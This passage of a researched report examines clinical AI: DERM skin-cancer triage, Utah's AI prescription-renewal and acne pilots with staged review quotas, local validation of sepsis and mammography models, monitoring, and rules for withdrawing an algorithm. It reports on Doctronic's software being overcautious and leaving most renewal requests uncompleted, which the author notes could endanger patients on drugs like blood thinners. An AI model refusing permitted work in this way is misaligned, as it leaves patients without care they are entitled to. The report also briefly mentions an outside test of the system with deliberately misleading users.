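The second reads find 18 more cancers, about one for every 220 reviews. At NICE's price of £8.20 a review, that is about £1,800 per cancer, not counting the cost of seeing the 1,600 to 2,000 patients whose discharge the reviewer overturned. In the Córdoba mammography trial, radiologists had to make about 3,600 readings to find one cancer among the images the AI would have cleared. Human review of DERM's discharges is therefore a much better use of a specialist's time, although many of the 18 would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely kill. The estimate combines figures from different studies. If DERM's specificity were 73%, as another study found, it would discharge more people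 and each extra cancer would take about 380 reviews to find.

### How DERM compares with dermatologists

The direct comparisons are small. In DERM-005, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. These percentages fit a sample of 67 cancers, of which DERM found 63 and the dermatologists 65. In DERM-003, DERM had a slightly higher sensitivity than face-to-face examination, at 96.0% against 93.8%. But its specificity was only 45.0%, compared with 77.4% for face-to-face examination. For lesions that had not been biopsied, the reference diagnosis in DERM-003 was also just a single dermatologist's opinion.

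NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. This is a weaker finding than non-inferiority, since neither study tested for equivalence. The lower limit of the interval for DERM-005 is 84.7%, so the data don't rule out a sensitivity far below the dermatologists'.

Data from routine NHS use are more plentiful but less complete. Skin Analytics reported a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, the type most likely to spread. It had data on 85,955 marks but could use only the 27,747 that a recent version of its software had assessed in hospital and that had a final diagnosis.

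Rated Doctor's *NICE Approves AI Tool to Triage Skin Cancer* gives a more impressive figure for DERM, a negative predictive value of 99.8% for melanoma. At that rate, if DERM discharged 4,000 of 10,000 people, eight of them would have melanoma. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the 10,000 had melanoma.

| Melanomas among 10,000 people | Missed at 99.8% | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value if 4,000 people were discharged at random |
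|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 84% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 92% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 8 | 96% | 98.0% |

A program with the same 99.8% could miss one melanoma in six or one in 25. Calculating the figure also requires knowing what happened to the people the program discharged, who are the least likely to have a biopsy.

### NICE's three-year condition

In draft guidance, NICE's committee asked for more research before the NHS used DERM, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The final guidance of May 2025 instead lets the NHS use it for three years while the company gathers evidence. NICE will then decide again. Pressure on the service helps explain the change. GPs referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not get an answer within 28 days.

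In the meantime, patients must give informed consent. NHS England advises each hospital to consider starting with second reads and to let DERM decide alone once staff are confident in how they use it. About a quarter of the marks on the pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles, or under a nail.

People with black or brown skin get a second read throughout the three years. The company's data showed no missed cancers in this group, but the group had very few cancers. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses. If the 27,747 usable marks followed the national pattern, about 1,700 were cancers, and at most about eight of those were in people from these groups. A program that missed three in ten such cancers would still have a 6% chance of catching all eight. These groups are also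 more likely to have marks on the palms and soles, which DERM cannot assess.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists two essential evidence gaps, DERM's accuracy in people with black or brown skin and its effect on the whole service, including appointments, biopsies, waiting times and the share of marks it can assess. It lists a direct comparison with dermatologists' accuracy as supporting evidence. The suggested studies would compare hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that do not, or the same hospital before and after it adopts DERM. Results with and without a second read are to be reported separately.

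NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of people from the urgent pathway, but some of that work will move to other parts of the service. DERM recognises only a limited set of harmless conditions, so a patient with a painful inflammatory disease may learn that it is not cancer and then join the routine queue to find out what it is. A dermatologist might have diagnosed and treated it at the first appointment. Some patients may also distrust a discharge by software alone and return to their GP.

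DERM's use is growing before these questions have been answered. Skin Analytics announced on 6 October 2026 that NHS England's South East region was introducing DERM, in what the company calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. A week earlier, it had publicised an evaluation by Chelsea and Westminster Hospital under the headline that the technology frees up 62% more dermatologist capacity. NICE did ask about capacity, among other things, but extra capacity does not show how many people with skin cancer DERM discharges. England's national cancer registry, which NICE lists as a possible data source, could help to show that. Researchers could count the people diagnosed with skin cancer within two years of being discharged by DERM, and compare them with similar patients discharged by a dermatologist.

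## Handing over consultations and prescriptions in stages

AutoPap and DERM each examine one image and choose from a short list of answers. A language model can take on far more of a doctor's work, including questioning the patient, making a diagnosis and choosing a drug. That makes it more useful than an image reader, but also harder to move from giving a second opinion to making the decision.

One difficulty is that a language model has to get the facts by asking. If a patient doesn't mention fainting last week and the model doesn't ask, the transcript will look reassuring to a doctor who reviews it later. Many decisions also have no single correct answer, since two good doctors may choose different drugs for the same blood pressure. Researchers therefore usually measure how often a model agrees with doctors, or ask specialists to rate its consultations, but neither method shows whether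 patients do better.

Companies also replace language models quickly, so a trial that follows patients for two years will probably report on a model that its maker has already replaced. By contrast, one version of Transpara stayed in use for years, which allowed five mammography studies to test it.

### Tests with actors and written cases

The best-known test of a whole consultation used AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. The actors held text consultations with AMIE and with 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

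This is better evidence than an exam score, because AMIE had to ask for the facts. But doctors rarely consult by typing, and the patients were actors following scripts. A real patient may forget a drug, play down a symptom or have two illnesses at once.

OpenAI's o3 outperformed internists on complex written cases taken from published case discussions. Doctors had already gathered and written up the facts, so o3 did not have to ask for anything. The result is strong evidence that a model can reason about a difficult case, but little evidence of whether it could run a clinic.

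The American company Doctronic compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, according to its proposal to the state of Utah, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, so the plans differed in only four visits although the diagnoses differed in 95. This may be because the exact diagnosis seldom changes the treatment in urgent care, or because the researchers counted loosely similar plans as a match. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and agreement with a clinician does not prove that either was right.

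Trials that measure patients' health are harder to run, and the Kenyan one tested software only as an aid to clinicians.

### Why insulin was a good place to start

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak et al., 2023) tested software in a much narrower role. The trial randomised 32 adults. Half used a smart speaker at home that asked about their blood sugar and insulin and told them what dose to take, and the other half had standard care.

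The median time to the best dose was 15 days with the software and more than 56 days with standard care. The exact figure for standard care is unknown because most of that group had not reached their best dose when the trial ended after eight weeks. By then, 13 of the 16 people using the software had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of 16 in standard care.

The software applied a dosing protocol that a clinician had prescribed, so it did not have to decide how to treat diabetes. Its advantage probably came from adjusting the dose whenever new readings justified a change, while a patient in standard care might wait weeks for someone to look at them. Giving software the primary role in a task like this can help a lot, even if its decisions are no better than a doctor's, because it removes the wait for a clinician.

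The trial was too small to establish safety. If the software caused a dangerous fall in blood sugar in 1 in 20 patients, there would still be a 44% chance that none of 16 patients would have one. This makes the quick feedback from daily readings even more important.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether software can take over some prescribing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months while it collects evidence. The agency that regulates the activity must agree. Federal law still applies, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

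Doctronic signed the first health agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. A patient verifies their identity, photographs the label or bottle and pays $4. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

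A doctor takes over if Surescripts shows a different dose, the answers conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient's condition suggests the drug may be causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed two of them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One was butalbital, a barbiturate that is used for headaches and can cause dependence. The other was flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them.

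Legion Health's pilot is narrower. It renews maintenance drugs for mental illness, such as SSRI antidepressants, and excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. Patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The software must hand the case over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

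August AI runs a third renewal pilot. As with the other two, its software can only renew medications that a physician has already prescribed and that are on a published list, which excludes controlled substances. Physicians review every renewal at first, and the company must meet its benchmarks before the software can send renewals directly to pharmacists. The company must also report to the state monthly.

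### The acne programme

In October 2026, Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One, Expect Fitness, offers symptom checks and physical therapy exercises. Another, from Nolla Health, goes further than the renewal pilots because its software diagnoses a condition and starts treatment.

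According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), an adult with acne scans their face with a $4.99-a-month app and fills in a medical history. The software then scores the acne's severity and chooses from eight treatments applied to the skin. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the treatments' side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness.

The software cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects. It must refuse or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drugs. The state calls these rules "hard stops". Patients can speak to a doctor for free at any hour.

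Choosing mild drugs limits the harm from a wrong prescription but not from a wrong diagnosis. A rash that is not acne might go untreated for months while the patient uses an acne cream. The reviewing doctors should therefore use the photographs to check the diagnosis, and also check that the drug suits it.

### Promotion by quota

All these pilots give the software more autonomy in the same three stages. Doctors first approve a set number of its decisions before they take effect, then check a larger number after they take effect, and finally check only a sample. The table shows the quotas for the three pilots with published figures.

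| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments | About 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions | Maintenance psychiatric drugs | Eight skin treatments for mild to moderate acne |
| Doctors review before sending | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 | First 100 |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Next 400, weekly |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
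| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Legion's figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce. For programmes that start new treatment, such as Nolla's, the state requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage. It says such a pilot can advance only after "hundreds of cases", which seems to conflict with a first quota of 100.

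The software gains a primary role as soon as doctors start reviewing its decisions after the prescription has gone out. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's own draft law would not count review as meaningful if clinicians check only a sample, check after the output has reached the patient, or have too many outputs to judge or too little time. The doctors' checks in the second stage would therefore not qualify, even though a doctor eventually looks at each case.

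A quota based on patient numbers also depends on the software staying the same. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous system optimization" and to use clinical outcomes in training. If the company changes the model after 200 reviews, the next 50 cannot show that the first 200 still apply. It would be safer to restart the count after any change that could affect a prescribing decision, or at least to rerun the earlier cases through the new version and have a doctor examine every decision that changed.

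### Reports, insurance and the name on the prescription

Doctronic must tell the state each month how many requests its software accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what patients complained about, and must include excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds after a prescription renewal may go to a hospital that has no reason to contact Doctronic, so the company could report no known harm even if patients had been harmed.

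The programmes that start treatment have stricter rules. They must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing all prescriptions. Outside auditors also examine anonymised decisions and test the safeguards.

Companies must insure themselves against malpractice claims involving AI or set aside their own funds to pay them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service.

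Every renewal also names a licensed physician, which the state presents as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for it. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules against physicians whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A harmed patient can still sue, but the physician has less reason to worry about their licence than the state's description suggests.

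### The results so far

Doctronic's software completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests the company received between January and September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The figures come from reports to the state that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Doctronic cites 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

According to State of Utah slides on the early data, doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful for decisions with no single right answer, where it would be unreasonable to expect a program to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other. The slides describe the risk in the disagreements as generally mild. An outside test found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, according to News From The States.

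The software's overcaution, which the slides call "good", is good for some drugs but not for others. A patient who waits an extra week for vitamin D won't be harmed, but one who runs out of apixaban could have a stroke. The state should therefore track what happened to the 1,700 or more requests the software did not complete, including how long those patients waited and whether they got their medicine elsewhere.

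Agreement rates can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 4 of 250 patients should not get their drug renewed. A program that approved everyone would agree with the doctors in 246 cases (98.4%) and pass Legion's first threshold. In the next stage, it could wrongly approve nine patients out of 1,000 and still pass. Doctronic's program, with its reported 97% agreement, would fail Legion's threshold but could be safer if its disagreements were mostly needless refusals.

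Nolla's rule on hard stops avoids this problem, because one dangerous approval blocks promotion however many easy cases the software gets right. The renewal pilots would benefit from the same rule. Doctors should also record their own decision before they see the software's, to guard against automation bias.

### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and interactions, adjusts the dose and makes sure the drug still works. Without that review, they warned, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

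The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal before it went out, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. These safeguards were a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but they did not address the board's concern about later stages, when software would renew prescriptions before a doctor reviewed them.

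Ordinary renewals may also be less thorough than the careful renewal the board describes. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is true in Utah, the software already asks more questions than many patients now get from a clinician. Neither the letter nor the reply includes an error rate for doctors' renewals. The state could measure it by having the same doctors review a mix of ordinary renewals and the software's, without knowing which were which.

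A more specific objection, from a critic in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic's software can't measure blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, although a pharmacist can. The insulin software had a recent blood sugar reading for each decision, but a patient's report of feeling fine is poor evidence of normal blood pressure, because high blood pressure rarely causes symptoms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's health record, which might contain a reading. A simpler rule would be to renew lisinopril only if the patient supplies a recent reading from home or a pharmacy.

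Under changes the state has since made, the board has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and sees new proposals before approval. Outside evaluators will also examine the proposals.

### Could the reviews reveal a rare serious error?

A serious error here means a decision that could put a patient in hospital, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone with signs of internal bleeding. The table shows the chance that a review would include at least one such error. For a review that finds none, it gives an upper limit on the error rate, calculated with the rule of three.

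| Decisions reviewed | Chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions | Chance for an error that occurs once in 10,000 | If doctors find none, the rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before sending) | 10% | 1% | 30 per 1,000 |
| 250 (Legion, before sending) | 22% | 2% | 12 per 1,000 |
| 500 (Nolla, both stages) | 39% | 5% | 6 per 1,000 |
| 1,250 (Legion, both stages) | 71% | 12% | 2.4 per 1,000 |

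Legion's software could therefore start sending prescriptions on its own even if it made a serious error in one case out of 100, because there would be an 8% chance of no such error among the first 250. The quotas can reveal frequent errors, but meeting them doesn't prove that serious errors are rare. These figures also hold only if the doctor recognises every error, which is impossible when the patient left out the important fact.

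Doctronic's original quota was even weaker because it required only 250 reviews in total for 192 drugs, little more than one per drug. Requiring 250 for each group of medicines is a clear improvement. If these groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, Doctronic needs 2,250 reviewed renewals before every class can advance. It had completed fewer than 600 by the end of September, so at most two classes could have reached 250.

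Vitamins and laxatives would still need the same 250 reviews as blood thinners, even though blood thinners are riskier. The state says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, so a smaller quota for vitamins and a much larger one for blood thinners would make sense. By the same reasoning, Nolla's smaller quota is easier to defend than Doctronic's, as long as Nolla's hard stops work.

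Sampling in the final stage would find rare errors slowly. At Doctronic's pace of fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, a 10% sample would contain about seven a month. If one renewal in 1,000 had a serious error, reviewers would find one about every 12 years. Doctors would use their time better by reviewing every case in which the patient reported a new symptom, started another drug or had recently been in hospital. They would still need a small random sample to find errors in cases that looked safe.

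Test patients could reveal some dangerous errors much sooner than reviews of ordinary requests. Suppose one request in 100 involves a hazard that should stop a renewal, and the software misses one hazard in ten. It would then make one serious error per 1,000 requests, so doctors would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. If actors or scripted accounts presented 30 cases that each contained a hazard, the chance of at least one miss would be 96%. The cases should include patients who mention the hazard only when asked, to check whether the software asks about it.

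Such tests can cover only hazards that someone has thought of. In the pneumonia project, nobody would have written a test for chest pain appearing to protect patients. To find unexpected harm, Utah would need to follow patients after their prescriptions are renewed. It could compare hospital admissions for bleeding and stroke between two similar groups of patients on blood thinners, one with prescriptions renewed by the software and the other by doctors.

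## Checking performance on site, and taking the role back

A hospital that adopts a system that worked elsewhere still has to check whether it works on its own patients. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) points out that regulators judge a product at one point in time and under set conditions. But the hospital may have newer scanners, sicker patients or different habits, a difference researchers call *distribution shift*.

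### The sepsis alarm

The best-known failure to check an algorithm on site involved sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction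 tool less accurate than claimed*, it raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

The gap probably arose in part because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

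Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before starting to use the model. If so, the model was not safe to use as delivered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that studies elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

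In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version had fixed weights, while the second is trained on data from each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran unseen on the same patients.

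The comparison is slightly biased towards the new version because doctors saw its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

Even with local training, no single threshold suited every site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to act on scores of 14 or more, while Emory, in Georgia, could set its threshold at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds still did not have sepsis. Epic told Vaidya that it now advises hospitals to validate its models locally, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

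### Running the system unseen

The safest way to test a model locally is to run it with its output hidden from clinicians. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test at a children's hospital in Toronto. The team had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On past images, its AUC was 0.90. On new patients it was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

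The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the old data and more often had a blocked right kidney. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the image format. The old images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model with the new cases and ran it silently again, still without using it in any child's care, and the AUC reached 0.91.

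This happened in the hospital that had built the model, so a system can fail without moving to a new site. A silent run is also easy to authorise, because it cannot affect care. An NHS hospital trust approved one for chest X-ray software as an ordinary service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But there is no formal guidance on how to conduct one, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes, so each hospital has to decide how long to run it and what result would stop the project. A silent run also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output.

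### Google's mammography system in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives the fullest account of these local checks. It covers the Google algorithm that Warren and colleagues tested as a second reader. On past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services, the algorithm found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

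The researchers then ran the algorithm silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, on 9,266 women. They used older images to set its threshold and fixed two limits in advance. Its recall rate could be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations had to be less than 2.5 times the usual number. After about two weeks, they reviewed the results and raised the threshold.

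| | Algorithm's recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

In those first two weeks, the algorithm would have recalled about 440 of 3,678 women, while the first readers chose about 175. The new threshold brought one service down to the limit, but the other was still well above it.

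The algorithm ranked the new images as well as the old ones, with an AUC of 0.98 on both, but more healthy women now scored above the old threshold. One likely cause was equipment. In the data from past years, the algorithm recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Breaking down the results by machine and checking which machines each site now used could have warned the team before the silent run began. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, which widened the gap.

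A new threshold can correct a shift of this kind. If the ranking itself gets worse, as it did in Toronto, no threshold will help, and the developer has to repair the input or retrain the model.

The team used recall rates because outcomes were not yet available, but they are a poor guide to missed cancers. About 8 in 1,000 women in the silent run had a cancer found at screening. If an algorithm suddenly missed half of these, its recall rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, far less than the ordinary variation from week to week. Raising a threshold also risks missing cancers, so a hospital should test the new setting on past cases with known outcomes, preferably cases imaged on its current machines.

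Subgroup checks need even more data. The researchers estimate that a fair comparison takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, and the whole silent run contained 73. At that rate, each group would need at least 19,000 women. For a group that makes up a tenth of those screened, the programme would have to screen 190,000 women in all. Even among the 115,973 past cases, women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers, and NHS records of ethnicity are incomplete. A single hospital therefore cannot show that an algorithm is equally accurate for every group, but it can look for large differences in recall rates and pass its results to a national body that combines them.

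The algorithm did not go into live use after the silent run. NHS rules require two human readers, the national screening software could not record an AI's result automatically, and eight of the nine services interviewed still used paper to move cases from one reader to the next.

### When nobody reads the cleared cases

In a silent run, people still read every case, so the programme can compare their readings with the algorithm's. Once the algorithm takes a primary role, the programme can no longer make that comparison for the cases the algorithm clears.

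Suppose an algorithm clears 20,000 mammograms a year and misses a cancer in 1 of every 1,000, or 20 a year. A radiologist rereads a random 5% of them, which is 1,000 cases. On average, the sample will contain one missed cancer, or two if the miss rate doubles. But by chance, it will contain two or more 26% of the time even if the rate hasn't changed, and none 14% of the time even if the rate has doubled. One year's audit is therefore not enough to determine whether the miss rate has doubled.

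The table shows how larger checks would perform, each with a number of misses that would trigger an alarm.

| Check | Misses expected normally | Misses expected if the rate doubles | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread 5% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8% | 32% |
| Reread 25% | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7% | 67% |
| Follow all 20,000 women | 20 | 40 | 30 | 2% | 96% |

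The first two rows are too optimistic, because they assume the radiologist spots every missed cancer. In the Norwegian study of a million mammograms, radiologists had found only 15% of the cancers in the images the algorithm rated safest. At that rate, rereading 1,000 cases a year would reveal a missed cancer about once every seven years. Rereading a random sample can still expose a major fault. If the algorithm began clearing women regardless of their images, the sample would contain about eight cancers, many of them obvious.

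Following everyone is much more informative. A programme can do this by *registry linkage*, matching its list of cleared women against the national cancer registry. This also finds cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. The London researchers found that local services' records of interval cancers could be incomplete, so a programme should not rely on those alone. As in a rule-out trial, the programme also has to compare the number of cancers it finds with the number expected under human reading.

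The drawback is that a British programme must wait three years for a complete count of one year's cases, and in that time it clears another 60,000 women. If the miss rate has doubled, 120 of them will have a missed cancer instead of 60. Interval cancers appear throughout those three years, so the programme should check the running total every few months.

Rereading the cleared cases that scored just below the threshold is faster and uses radiologists' time better than rereading a random sample. If the 1,000 highest-scoring cleared cases contained five of the 20 missed cancers, a doubling in missed cancers would raise the audit's expected count from five to ten, instead of from one to two. But this method would miss cancers that the algorithm scored far below the threshold, so the programme also needs to reread some cases at random.

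The quickest way to spot a problem is to monitor what goes into the algorithm and how it sorts the cases. The programme can track the make of scanner, the file format, patients' ages, the spread of scores and the share of cases cleared without waiting for diagnoses. If the algorithm processes about 640 mammograms a week and normally clears 60% of them, a fall to 50% would stand out within a week, since chance rarely moves the figure by more than four points. This monitoring would have caught both the PNG files in Toronto and the high recall rates in London. It cannot establish whether patients were harmed, and it could miss a fault that leaves the overall numbers unchanged.

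Hospitals that use the same version can also pool their audits. If 20 programmes of this size each reread 5%, together they would look for a rise from 20 missed cancers to 40, although a fault at one site could go unnoticed in the total. For a single programme, the most practical combination is weekly monitoring of inputs, a small reread of both random and near-threshold cases, and linkage to the registry.

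### Rules for demotion

Hospitals have few examples to follow when they need to return an algorithm to a secondary role. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that recommend planning for an algorithm's withdrawal, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire one. The first sepsis model stayed in use for a long time, which suggests that hospitals are slow to act.

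Before going live, a hospital should write down what would make it take the role back from the algorithm. Otherwise, staff who have come to rely on the saved time will find reasons to wait for more data. In London, one service still exceeded the preset recall limit after the threshold changed. In a silent run, staff would investigate that result, but in live use the rule would have to specify whether the algorithm stops. A workable rule for the imaginary programme might suspend clearing at once if the weekly share of cleared cases moves by more than six percentage points, if a new scanner arrives or if the software changes unexpectedly. It might also require a formal review if 30 cancers are missed in a year's cases.

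Someone on duty must have the power to act on the trigger. A screening director or lead radiologist should be able to suspend the algorithm the same day, without needing agreement from colleagues or the maker. Restoring it should take a group decision based on new evidence. Making it easier to stop than to restart is sensible when a wrong suspension only adds reading time. It is less sensible when suspension would mean a long wait for care or a less accurate human decision. In those cases the rule should include a middle course, such as keeping the algorithm running while clinicians review its riskiest decisions first.

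A suspension protects future patients but does not help those the algorithm has already cleared. Suppose a faulty scanner produced a third of the images for four months before anyone noticed. The algorithm would have cleared about 2,200 of those women. Having two radiologists reread all their mammograms would take about 31 hours in total, at the 25 seconds per reading that the London researchers assumed. The programme can limit the rereading to these women only if it recorded the scanner, software version, threshold and score for every case. Otherwise it would have to reread all 20,000 cases from that year. With a chatbot that renews prescriptions, somebody would have to contact the patients as well as reread the transcripts.

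Software updates raise a different problem, because the evidence applies to the version that was tested. American regulators can approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out in advance what a maker may change and how it will test those changes. Such a plan makes an update lawful, but the hospital still has to check the new version locally. It can run the new version silently beside the old one and have radiologists read the cases that only the new version would clear, because those are the cases where the update adds a risk of missing disease.

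Frequent updates can also replace a version before follow-up on it is complete, as happens with language models. A programme could insist on keeping one version for longer. It could also store its images and run each new version on old cases with known outcomes, although that would not test the new version on new equipment.

### Whether the old method is still available

Demoting an algorithm works only if people can take its work back. In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently and simultaneously, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. The alerts were only advice, which shows that an organisation can come to depend on a system that has never had a primary role. In screening, the second readers may have left, and cervical programmes have largely replaced the method that AutoPap once automated.

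Clinicians who remain may also have lost some skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

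| | Before the software arrived | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to prompts become less attentive without them. If so, some trials of the software may have overstated its benefit, because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison worse at working without it.

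The study was not randomised, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the fall persisted after adjustment for age and sex.

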